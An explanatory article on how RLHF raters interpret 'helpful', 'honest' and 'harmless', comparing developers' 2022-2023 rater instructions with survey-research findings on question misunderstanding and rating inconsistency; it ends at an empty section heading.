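# How raters interpret "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" when they compare language model answers

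## How ratings train a language model and how survey questions are tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of the models' answers. A developer pays raters, who are crowdworkers or contractors, to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, usually by a criterion such as "more helpful", "more honest" or "more harmless". A rater may interpret the criterion differently from the developer, but the model still learns from the rater's choice.

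Survey researchers face the same problem, because people who answer a government questionnaire about smoking or work also interpret ordinary words differently. Statistical agencies therefore run cognitive pretests before a survey goes into the field. An interviewer asks a few people to answer the draft questions and explain what they thought the questions meant. Whether such interviews could have helped the developers of language models depends on how a rater's choice changes a model and how a person arrives at an answer.

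### From a choice to a reward

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents two answers to a question about improving sleep. One is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and keeping the bedroom quiet and dark. The other is a formatted plan with a goal, a numbered list for tonight, daily habits and a simple rule at the end. Suppose a rater must choose the more helpful answer. The rater clicks on one, and the developer stores the prompt, both answers and the click.

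*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how ratings were used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The team hired about 40 contractors and started with a version of GPT-3 that had already learned, from examples the contractors wrote, to follow instructions. For each prompt, a rater ranked four to nine answers. Ranking saves time because putting four answers in order yields six comparisons, and putting nine in order yields 36. The researchers used the rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

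The last stage needed no raters. The language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. A penalty limited how far the language model could change from its starting point. Any feature of an answer that raised its score could therefore spread to answers that no rater had judged.

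RLHF is now only one part of the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Lambert places it between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and associates it mainly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. Other AI systems now supply some of the preference labels, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), but people still do this work too. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, excerpted on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, mentions workers who help improve the models through "preference selection", and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning.

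To get from clicks to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend on one thing, the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and the expression on the right is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. As A's lead grows, the probability climbs towards 100% without reaching it. Solving for the gap gives the logarithm of the odds:

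$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If 60% of raters prefer the long sleep plan to the short answer, the formula implies a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The reward model starts with no gap between the two scores and learns one in training. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With 60 choices for the plan and 40 against, a gap of zero gives an average loss of 0.693. A gap of 0.41 gives 0.673, the lowest possible. A gap of 2, which would predict that 88% of raters choose the plan, gives 0.927. Training therefore pushes the gap towards the value that matches the proportions in the data, whether the gap is too small or too large.

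A reward of 3 has no fixed meaning, because adding 10 to every score would leave all the predicted choices the same. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point by convention, so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero. The scores rank answers, and they are connected to the meaning of "helpful" only through the choices they were fitted to.

### A choice without its reason

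The reward model's training data record which answer the rater chose but not why. Suppose a hundred raters compare the two sleep answers, and 60 choose the plan. All hundred may have judged by the developer's sense of "helpful", in which case the plan was slightly better by that standard. Or only fifty may have judged that way and split 25 to 25, while the other fifty took "helpful" to mean "tells me more" and chose the plan by 35 to 15. Both cases produce the same 60-to-40 split and the same gap of 0.41, but in the second the two answers were equally good by the developer's standard, so the gap should have been zero.

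Few pairs of answers get a hundred raters, and most get only a handful of judgments. A reward model therefore has to learn its scores from many different pairs, so it relies on features of the text that go with being chosen across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* says that the reward stands for whatever aspects of the answer the person was using. Opposing interpretations partly cancel, so if some raters want more detail and as many want less, detail earns little either way. But an interpretation that many raters share favors the same kind of answer in many comparisons, and training can then turn it into a general preference for, say, numbered lists.

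Developers can, to some extent, record the reasons for raters' choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions datasets that include written critiques or judgments on separate rules, and the InstructGPT raters also ticked boxes for particular faults, such as made-up facts. But the loss that Ouyang and colleagues used to train their reward model uses only which of two answers the rater preferred, so it ignores those ticks. Their raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for so complex a task. The disagreements may come from differences of taste, mistakes or different understandings of the task, and the loss treats them all alike.

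Some developers now do without a separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, and each pair still records only which answer the rater preferred.

### Four steps in answering a question

If the data don't include the reason for a choice, someone has to study how the rater made it. Survey research has a standard account of how people answer questions, which Roger Tourangeau set out in a 1984 paper for a seminar of cognitive scientists and survey researchers. The paper is one of the *Background Papers* by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues. Tourangeau wrote that a respondent has to understand the question, recall the relevant facts, make a judgment if the question calls for one, and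 select a response.

Tourangeau's example is a question about whether you have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. Some people will take that to mean this calendar week and the one before, and others exactly the last fourteen days, so they differ at the stage of understanding. They may then remember two similar visits as one. If they remember a visit but not its date, they have to judge whether it falls inside the period, and people tend to place emotionally striking events too close to the present. Finally, when they reply, they may leave out an embarrassing visit, or be unsure whether a telephone call to the doctor counts and guess what the interviewer wants. Tourangeau did not think that everyone follows these steps in order. Some people pick an answer before the interviewer has finished reading the question.

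A rater who compares two answers about sleep does much the same work. The rater must decide what "helpful" covers, recall what they know about sleep and what the instructions said, weigh one answer against the other, and fit the result to the buttons on the screen. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their raters also had to guess what a stranger had wanted, because most of the prompts came from customers. An error at any of these steps leads to a click on the wrong answer, but the remedies differ. A rater who does not know that a piece of medical advice is false needs knowledge or time to check, which a better definition of "helpful" will not provide.

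A cognitive interview is a way to examine the steps separately. *Cognitive Interviewing*, by Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, describes a process in which a person answers the draft question and then tells the interviewer how and why they answered as they did. The interviewer follows up with probes, which for a rater might include "What does 'helpful' mean to you here?" A round usually has five to 15 interviews.

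### What counts as smoking a cigarette

The tobacco questionnaire that goes with the Current Population Survey, a large US government survey, opens with a very plainly worded question: "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" The answer sorts people into smokers and nonsmokers, who then get different questions.

Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad put the questionnaire to 125 people in New York. Each person answered by telephone in a laboratory, filled in a multiple-choice form about what the words had meant to them, then answered the same questions again with the official definitions alongside. In *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, Conrad and Schober (2005) report that some people had counted cigars, pipes or marijuana as cigarettes, while some had left out cigarettes they had only taken a puff from or had not bought themselves.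 These differing interpretations led 10% of respondents down the wrong branch of the questionnaire. In *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, a later analysis of 131 interviews, Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad (2018) found that 12% gave a different answer to the 100-cigarette question once they had the definition.

Some answers may change even when people read the question the same way, since people also change their answers for no visible reason. *Clarifying question meaning in a household telephone survey* (2000), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, asked 227 people about housing and purchases, and asked them again a week later. In the second interview, 22% of answers changed when the interviewer could explain the terms, and 11% changed when the interviewer could not. The questions and people were different, so the 11% does not apply directly to the smoking study, but ordinary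 wavering probably accounts for some of the 12% there. The multiple-choice form is better evidence of how people understood the terms, because on it they reported directly what they had counted.

Misreadings were also much more common than wrong answers. According to Conrad and Schober, respondents departed from the official definition on at least one point more than 59% of the time, but they gave an answer that they later corrected in only 45% of those cases. A misreading doesn't always change the answer. Someone who has never used tobacco, for example, will say "no" whether or not cigars count. Similarly, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "detailed" should choose the wrong answer only when the more detailed answer isn't the better one by the developer's standard.

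Conrad and Schober suggest that respondents did not ask what the question meant because they had little reason to suspect an ordinary word, and because a misunderstanding does them no harm, since the spoiled data are the researcher's problem. In a laboratory test, they and their colleagues let people see definitions with one click. People who were looking up information to complete a task clicked in 47.7% of the awkward cases, compared with 23.4% for people who were answering a survey. A rater's position looks more like the survey respondent's. The InstructGPT team answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, which is an advantage over most surveys, but a chat room helps only raters who already suspect that a word's meaning is in doubt.

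The Census Bureau had pretested the cigarette question. DeMaio, Ciochetto and colleagues (1991), in *Report on Results of Cognitive Interviewing for the CPS Tobacco Use Supplement*, held 21 interviews and recorded that nobody had difficulty with it. But people interpreted the next question, about when they had started smoking "fairly regularly", in different ways. One person took the phrase to mean a couple of cigarettes a day and another a whole pack, and three of eleven had not taken it into account until the interviewer probed. The interviews therefore revealed the problem with "fairly regularly" but missed the one in the plainer-looking cigarette question. In a more recent government health questionnaire, CDC's *Smoking and Tobacco Use*, the 100-cigarette question comes with a card showing which products to include and exclude.

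"Helpful" is more like "fairly regularly" than "cigarette", and judging it also requires an opinion. The evidence available to Conrad and Schober suggested that people disagree about what terms mean in opinion questions at least as much as in factual ones. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF measures real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable.

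Developers of language models intended particular meanings for "helpful", "honest" and "harmless", but their raters have at times rewarded length, agreement, a confident tone and evasion. Some of that may come from how raters read the three words, and some from causes that asking about the words would not reveal. Which differences between the intended meanings and the raters' readings could developers have found before they trained reward models on the raters' choices?

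## What raters were told the three words mean

We can tell whether a rater misread "helpful" only if we know what the developer meant by it. The trio of "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" comes from a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, and in 2022 Anthropic and OpenAI each described how they had paid raters to apply it. Anthropic mostly let raters decide what the words meant. OpenAI wrote definitions, but the excerpt in its paper comes from the final evaluations, not from the ratings that trained its reward model.

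### Anthropic's appeal to intuition

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote that they wanted to test training methods, not prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, so they mostly let raters interpret the words as they saw fit. The researchers expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as rules. They also hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as much value for the effort as a smaller dataset checked more thoroughly.

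Each rater talked with a model. At every turn, the rater saw two answers and picked the "more helpful and honest" one to continue the conversation. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic released the comparisons as a public dataset, HH-RLHF.

Survey designers avoid questions like "which is more helpful and honest?" because they ask about two things at once. If one answer is more helpful and the other more honest, a rater can't report both with a single click. Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful", which makes honesty part of helpfulness, but raters still had to decide how much weight to give it. Because raters judged the two together, the dataset contains no comparisons on honesty alone. Bai and colleagues did not consider this a serious gap, because they thought methods other than human feedback might be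 better at making models honest.

The researchers started with US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. From this group they kept the best writers, based on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, guessing that someone who writes well also judges answers well. They did not select anyone for agreeing with the researchers or with other raters. They had tried letting raters review each other's conversations, but found that agreement was a poor guide to quality. Raters who brought up difficult topics got lower scores because the two answers were harder to tell apart.

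If 20 people supplied 80% of the 44,000 comparisons in the first batch of helpfulness data, each made 4% of them on average, or 1,760. The work was still concentrated later, when the team worked regularly with about 30 selected raters. Roughly half of them came from Mechanical Turk, and that half usually made 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons each week.

Twenty raters are a small sample, so their interpretations may not be representative. Suppose half of all potential raters take "helpful" to mean "detailed". A random group of 20 would include ten such raters on average, but about half the time it would include at least 12 or at most eight. Collecting more comparisons from the same 20 people would not correct the imbalance. With 1,000 raters who contributed equally, the share would rarely be more than three percentage points from 50%.

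### Sixty-three percent agreement

The researchers later compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 comparisons. They agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. Two people who guess will agree half the time, so the figure is lower than it sounds. Suppose that rater and researcher always agree on some share *s* of the comparisons and agree only by luck on the rest. Then

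$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.63$$

and *s* is 0.26. On this crude model, they shared a judgment on about a quarter of the pairs.

The word "helpful" isn't a good explanation for the other three quarters. The team suspected that the 320 comparisons were an unrepresentative sample, since the reward model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set. People who know exactly what a project wants also disagree. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, which Ouyang and colleagues cite for comparison, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. That makes 73% a better benchmark for the 63% than 100% is, although the tasks were different and that may explain part of the gap.

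### The guidance that went with the intuitions

Raters also received more guidance than the policy of leaving the words open suggests. They saw basic instructions in a pop-up window, and those on the helpfulness task could open a longer page with examples. On that page, raters were asked to consider whether an answer was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, of the kind a friend or an expert might make. What counted as help depended on the request. Someone who describes a difficult personal situation may want empathy, while someone with a practical question wants a concise answer.

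One example on the page, which largely serves as a definition, ranked three answers to a request for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. An answer that quoted $317 for a particular date was "terrible", because the model had no way to know the price. An answer that said it couldn't search the internet and so couldn't help was good. The best answer admitted the same limits, but also suggested a search engine and said that such tickets probably cost a few hundred dollars.

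The researchers also discussed hard cases with their selected raters every day on Slack, a workplace chat service. Partway through the project, they sent these raters a message with more advanced suggestions. For harmlessness, they suggested asking the model for vital information and treating factual errors, or perhaps only confident ones, as harmful. A false claim about a drug could therefore count against "helpful and honest" in one task and as "harmful" in the other. The larger pool of general workers, who mainly judged harm, was not in the Slack group. If a general worker judged a rude answer more harmful than a politely false one and a selected rater disagreed, they may simply have received different instructions.

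### OpenAI's definitions

For InstructGPT, OpenAI gave raters definitions along with the questions. In the excerpt of the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published, OpenAI asked raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless.

A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. Among other things, it uses clear language, addresses the question the user meant to ask even if they asked it badly, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. If an instruction is too confusing, the helpful response is to ask for clarification.

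Ouyang and colleagues replaced "honest" with "truthful". Judging honesty would require comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and they saw no way to find out what a model believes, so they settled for judging whether its statements are true. By their definition, a truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead the user, and a truthful summary adds no details that aren't in the original text.

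The definition of "harmless" is the broadest. It rules out physical, psychological or social harm to people, and damage to property, the environment, and institutions or resources that human well-being depends on. The examples are narrower: abusive language, sexual or violent content that nobody asked for, bad real-world advice, and encouragement of illegal activity.

Answers that are good by one standard are often bad by another, so raters also got a rule for trading the standards off. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness outranked helpfulness. Raters were to prefer the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as a loan application, therapy, or medical or legal advice. Under this rule, a full walking tour of Rome that gets the year of a church wrong should beat an accurate answer that names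 only two sights. An answer about drug doses with a similar error should lose to an accurate but less helpful one, because medical advice is high-stakes. In borderline cases, raters were to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

All of this comes from the instructions for the final evaluations. When the same company collected the ratings that trained its models, it told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the opposite order would have forced difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request, because different applications carry different risks, and that a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the evaluations because that was what they really cared about.

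Anyone looking for misreadings in the InstructGPT training data therefore has to be careful about which instructions they judge raters by. A rater who chose a useful but slightly unsafe answer may have followed the training instructions exactly, yet would look mistaken if judged by the excerpt. The excerpt also doesn't show how the training instructions defined the three words. The instructions changed during the project as the researchers gave feedback, revised the questions and clarified confusing or inconsistent points.

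Early on, raters had to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped this question because they found it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. A toxic passage would do harm in a public chatbot but could be useful to someone building a filter for toxic language. The team replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether an answer denigrates a protected group or contains violent content. The raters may have understood the word "harmful" perfectly well but lacked the facts they needed to apply it.

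### Nineteen people who found the instructions clear

OpenAI also screened its raters for agreement with its researchers. Candidates ranked answers and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. This should have favored people who already read the criteria as the researchers did, but it did not visibly increase agreement among the raters themselves. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, slightly less than the 77.3% in a second group who took no screening test and supplied no training data.

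The team then asked the raters, in a voluntary and anonymous survey, whether the instructions had made clear what they were supposed to do. Nineteen of the roughly 40 people hired answered. Eleven strongly agreed and eight agreed.

This is weak evidence that they understood "helpful" as OpenAI did. More than half of the raters may not have replied, and the 19 who did were answering their employer and were generally positive; all of them also said they were glad to have done the work. The larger problem is that the survey asked whether people felt the task was clear, and a person who takes "helpful" to mean "thorough" finds the word clear. The New Yorkers who counted cigars as cigarettes would probably have called that question clear too.

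### Llama 2 and the years since

Meta had raters judge helpfulness and safety, which replaced harmlessness, for Llama 2, a family of models it released in 2023. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have disclosed, quotes Meta's definitions. Helpfulness was how well an answer fulfilled the user's request and provided the information requested, and safety was whether the answer was unsafe. Raters judged the two in separate tasks with separate guidelines, so they didn't have to weigh one against the other in a single judgment. Meta mentioned truthfulness to the people who wrote example answers for training, but its comparisons had no criterion called truthfulness.

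These small differences in wording could matter a good deal. Providing the requested information is a narrower aim than helping someone solve their task, so a rater given the narrower aim might see less value in a sympathetic reply or a clarifying question. The three projects also treated "honest" differently. Anthropic made it half of a joint criterion, OpenAI used "truthful" instead, and Meta did not make it a separate basis for comparison. A rater who correctly applied one company's standard could therefore make wrong judgments by using the same standard at another.

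It is much harder to establish what later raters were told. Chalkidis reviewed public documents for six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Most of the detail comes from the early papers. Only the InstructGPT team had shared its full guidelines, and Anthropic had shared excerpts from its 2022 project. The reports on GPT-4 and its successors do not explain how raters should weigh one goal against another. The reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention outside firms that manage the workers who select preferred answers, but do not set out the criteria the way the 2022 paper did.

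Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 is a partial exception. Its developers listed six labeling criteria with a short description of each: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and debiasing. This list separates conciseness from helpfulness, while OpenAI's 2022 excerpt counted a rambling answer as unhelpful. A rater who called a long-winded answer helpful would therefore contradict OpenAI's wording, but might be applying Alibaba's list correctly if they marked the answer down for conciseness. For Qwen 3, the published description mentions only helpfulness, engagement and style.

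Chalkidis thinks companies may have gone silent because they have nothing new to report about human feedback, because their papers now concentrate on reasoning and other new abilities, and because AI systems have taken over much of the rating. He doesn't rule out commercial secrecy. A company may well give its raters long private definitions. His survey covers only what developers had chosen to release by the time he wrote it, so it leaves out leaked guidelines and anything published later. Because of the silence, the best public evidence about the intended meanings comes from 2022 and 2023 and concerns models that are long out of date.

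### Are the words too vague to train on?

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, argue that developers have been reluctant to say what the three words mean. They single out Anthropic's decision to let raters interpret the words as they saw fit. In their view, this shows a lack of commitment to clear rules about acceptable behavior and invites inconsistent ratings and diluted ethical standards. Raters may not know the research on how language models cause harm, and they judge isolated examples, but much of the harm arises from the setting in which people use a system. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also point out that Askell and colleagues called their own criteria at least somewhat subjective and said that those who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment.

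Some of this goes too far. They suggest that Anthropic's hands-off approach may have encouraged others to report progress on the three goals without defining them, citing the InstructGPT paper as an example. But that paper includes a page of definitions, and it can't have followed Anthropic's lead, since Bai and colleagues cite it as earlier work. Anthropic's raters also had the flight example and others like it.

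The argument for leaving the words open is that it lets in more points of view, and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues concede that it allows a wide range of interpretations. Defining the words isn't neutral either. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their models reflected the preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers. Some evidence also suggests that the loose approach worked. Anthropic had earlier written a set of comparisons, each with one answer meant to be better. A reward model trained on the loosely instructed ratings picked that answer 86% of the time, while people in a separate test averaged 75%. The largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, as one would expect if raters' individual quirks partly cancel out in training.

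Quirks that many raters share don't cancel out, however. In the three cases where the reward model was most confidently wrong, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. A wide range of interpretations is also useful only to someone who can tell them apart. HH-RLHF records only the raters' choices, so the diversity that Anthropic hoped for is hard to recover from the data.

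The argument for leaving the words open to interpretation is also much stronger for disagreements about values than for disagreements about wording. A company might reasonably want many views on whether a joke about religion is harmful, because people hold different values and no researcher has the authority to decide for them. Whether "helpful" includes brevity is mostly a question of wording. The instructions can answer it without overriding anyone's values, and the developer would learn very little about what people want by letting raters disagree about it.

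### Where the instructions give a verdict

The 2022 instructions are vague, but they do settle some of the cases in which raters are suspected of error. Anthropic asked for concise answers to practical requests, and OpenAI, in the excerpt, warned against answers that ramble or repeat the question, so a rater who rewards padding departs from both. Neither company said how to choose between a short, sufficient answer and a longer one whose extra material is useful. A rater who prefers the long plan for better sleep to the single sentence therefore hasn't clearly misread the instructions.

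Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted their models to contradict users who are wrong about a fact. Anthropic encouraged raters to ask why machine screws are important when cooking pasta, in the hope that the model would learn to object. OpenAI gave the example of a user asking why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A truthful answer must reject that premise, not merely call the matter unclear. The published guidance has much less on opinions, where there may be no fact to correct.

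Anthropic gave raters the firmest guidance on confidence, telling them to distrust strong claims and statistics and to expect more humility on sensitive questions. It also asked them to check facts, although the researchers did not expect much checking. Its guidance for the helpfulness task called for a polite refusal when a request was highly inappropriate. The guidance set no threshold for "highly inappropriate", so a rater with a low one could reward a great deal of evasion without breaking any written rule.

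## Different readings and other reasons why ratings differ

A rater's choice may go against the instructions because the rater misunderstood a word, was swayed by an answer's layout, had no opinion, or did not read the answers. Clearer wording would help in some of these cases but not in others, so a developer who wants better ratings has to know the cause.

The two answers about sleep, one a single sentence of advice and the other a longer plan with a numbered list, can serve as a test case. Suppose a rater picks the plan, although the developer has decided that a helpful answer to a practical question gives people what they need and no more, and that the short answer better meets this standard.

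### Six reasons to pick the longer answer

The rater may understand "helpful" differently from how the developer intended it, and think that a helpful answer is a detailed one. Such a rater can explain why they chose the plan, and would probably switch if someone told them what the developer meant.

Another rater understands "helpful" as the developer does, but the numbered list makes the plan look more careful than it is. The list is then an unnoticed cue that affects the choice, even though the rater doesn't believe that numbering makes an answer more helpful and would say so if asked.

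Someone who sleeps well may find both answers sensible and pick one only because the task requires a choice. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related, which suggested that many respondents had no opinion to report.

Other raters have an opinion that isn't settled. The same rater may prefer the short answer after reading five rambling ones, and the plan after reading five curt ones. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, because the person forms it while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind.

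Ratings can also differ because of inattention. A rater in a hurry may assume the longer answer is better and choose it without reading. Other raters may understand the developer's standard but reject it. For example, a rater may think an assistant should push people towards better habits, while the developer thinks it should answer the question and leave the rest to the user. A clearer definition of "helpful" won't settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

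Three small experiments would separate most of these causes. The table shows what one would expect each rater to do.

| Why the rater chose the plan | Same pair a week later | Same plan without the numbering | Developer's definition on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent reading | Same choice | Same choice | Often switches |
| Unnoticed cue | Usually the same choice | Often switches | Usually the same choice |
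| Non-attitude | Close to a coin toss | Close to a coin toss | Close to a coin toss |
| Constructed preference | Depends on what comes to mind | May switch | May switch |
| Inattention | May switch if the rater reads the answers this time | Same choice if the plan still looks longer | No effect if the rater skips the definition too |
| Different values | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |

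These are only tendencies. For example, a rater with no opinion may always click the left-hand answer instead of choosing at random, and will look perfectly reliable until the developer swaps the two sides.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a paper on modeling disagreement among raters, divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the rater, and notes that they interact. For example, ambiguous language can lead people from different groups to interpret the same text in systematically different ways. Many divergent readings arise this way, when the developer uses a vague word and raters interpret it according to their backgrounds.

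### Two groups with identical ratings

Suppose a developer asks two groups of raters to compare the sleep answers. In the divided group, 60% of raters take "helpful" to mean "detailed" and always pick the longer answer, while 40% take it to mean "to the point" and always pick the shorter one. In the wavering group, every rater has a 60% chance of picking the longer answer each time, regardless of their earlier choices.

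Both groups choose the longer answer 60% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives both the same reward gap of about 0.41. Agreement between raters doesn't distinguish the groups either. Two people drawn at random from the divided group both prefer the longer answer with probability 0.36 and both prefer the shorter with probability 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time. The same calculation applies to the wavering group.

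The groups differ only when the developer shows each rater the same pair again. Everyone in the divided group repeats their choice, so retest agreement is 100%. In the wavering group it is

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

Showing the pair five times in all would usually identify a wavering rater, who has only about a 9% chance of making the same choice every time.

A developer who used this test to remove unreliable raters would remove those who waver but keep everyone in the divided group, including the 60% who misunderstand the word. If every rater took "helpful" to mean "detailed", they would agree with themselves and with each other every time, and the data would show no sign of the misreading.

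Psychologists who design tests call this problem measurement non-invariance, which means the same question measures different things in different people. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect it. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" has a genuine and stable preference, but is answering a different question from the one the developer asked.

If the developer records who made each choice, the division will also show up across different pairs, because some people will always choose the longer answer and others the shorter one. But a stable difference like this can come from values or taste as easily as from different readings of a word. To find out which, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews, or statistical tests of whether a question works differently in different groups of people.

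Raters often disagree with their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, had ten raters judge the same answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Raters who each picked their favorite 80% of the time would produce that result, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Where a rater had originally called one answer only slightly better, they preferred the same answer in 17 of 29 comparisons (58.6%), close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers therefore tested their models only on comparisons where the rater had called one answer much better. Shifting interpretations of a word like "helpful" are unlikely to explain the changes, because the raters were asked only which answer they would prefer to receive.

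It is also hard to tell why raters disagree from the kinds of answers they disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined comparisons on which raters had split and found that they often disagreed about length, format, refusals and matters of taste. Two people who disagree about length may understand "helpful" differently, or they may understand it the same way and prefer different lengths.

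### The same greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. They sort ratings into four categories. Non-attitudes contain no information about what people want, so developers should discard them or give them less weight. Constructed preferences contain some information, so developers should ask better questions and use the answers cautiously. Measurement artifacts come from faults in the task or from raters who misuse the scale or don't read, so developers should repair the task or screen the raters. Developers can train on genuine preferences, including ones that aren't yet firm.

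Divergent readings don't fit neatly into this scheme. They reflect a genuine preference, which is a reason to train on the ratings, but also a flaw in the question, which is a reason to fix it. The question has to be fixed first, because otherwise the reward model learns a real preference that was recorded under the wrong term.

The first dataset, PRISM, contains scores out of 100 that people from many countries gave to chat models' answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs in which the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They kept only the 44 pairs with the same prompt, answer and model, whose scores differed by 35 points on average. They classified these pairs themselves, considering, among other things, the subject, the quality of the answer and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

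They called 25 of the 44 cases non-attitudes. In one, a rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 were constructed preferences. One person gave a model's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four were measurement artifacts, such as a 47 for an answer that only repeated the prompt and that the same rater had also scored as 1. The last was a genuine but unsettled preference about a model's agreement with a political statement.

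These proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are. The researchers selected cases because the scores differed, which leaves out all the stable ratings, and 44 is a small sample. Some raters may also account for several cases, since a rater who gives one greeting three different scores produces three pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases about greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, and they consider this support for their categories. But this result is largely built into their method, because they had reasoned in advance that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same. Their matching rules also did not account for what the rater had seen just before, which could make the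 same greeting look better or worse.

The paper also does not give a reliable estimate of how often PRISM raters are inconsistent. Large differences appear in 20% of pairs of similar exchanges (136 of 683) in the main analysis, but in 55% in a robustness check that uses the same similarity threshold and a much larger pool of pairs.

People can fail to notice that an answer isn't the one they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 raters compared AI-written answers, and in four trials per person the researchers presented the rejected answer as the rater's choice. Of the 50 raters, 39 detected none of the four swaps. Some of these raters justified the answer they had rejected, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, though some people may have noticed a swap and said nothing. The reasons raters give in interviews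 may also be unreliable, because people can invent them afterwards.

### How wording affects harm ratings

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people on the research platform Prolific to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a question about how to traffic children as an example of 100, and told people to rate the rest according to their own values and judgment. The raters judged prompts rather than models' answers, so the results may not apply to comparisons of answers.

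Ghafouri and colleagues picked seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which they considered the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

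Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference that depends on surface wording. Lack of knowledge might explain it just as well, since few people know what boron does in a reactor. Large differences occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor prompts and 22% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software, but in only 5% for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which anyone can understand.

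Raters may also have interpreted "harmful" differently for another pair of prompts. In both, the writer asks about household items that people use to injure themselves, but in one the writer explains that they want to avoid the risks. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find this version less harmful, but about two thirds scored the two within 15 points of each other. This makes sense if those raters took "harmful" to refer to the information requested rather than the writer's motive. Raters could apply either interpretation consistently, and we can't tell from the scores which one they used.

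### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

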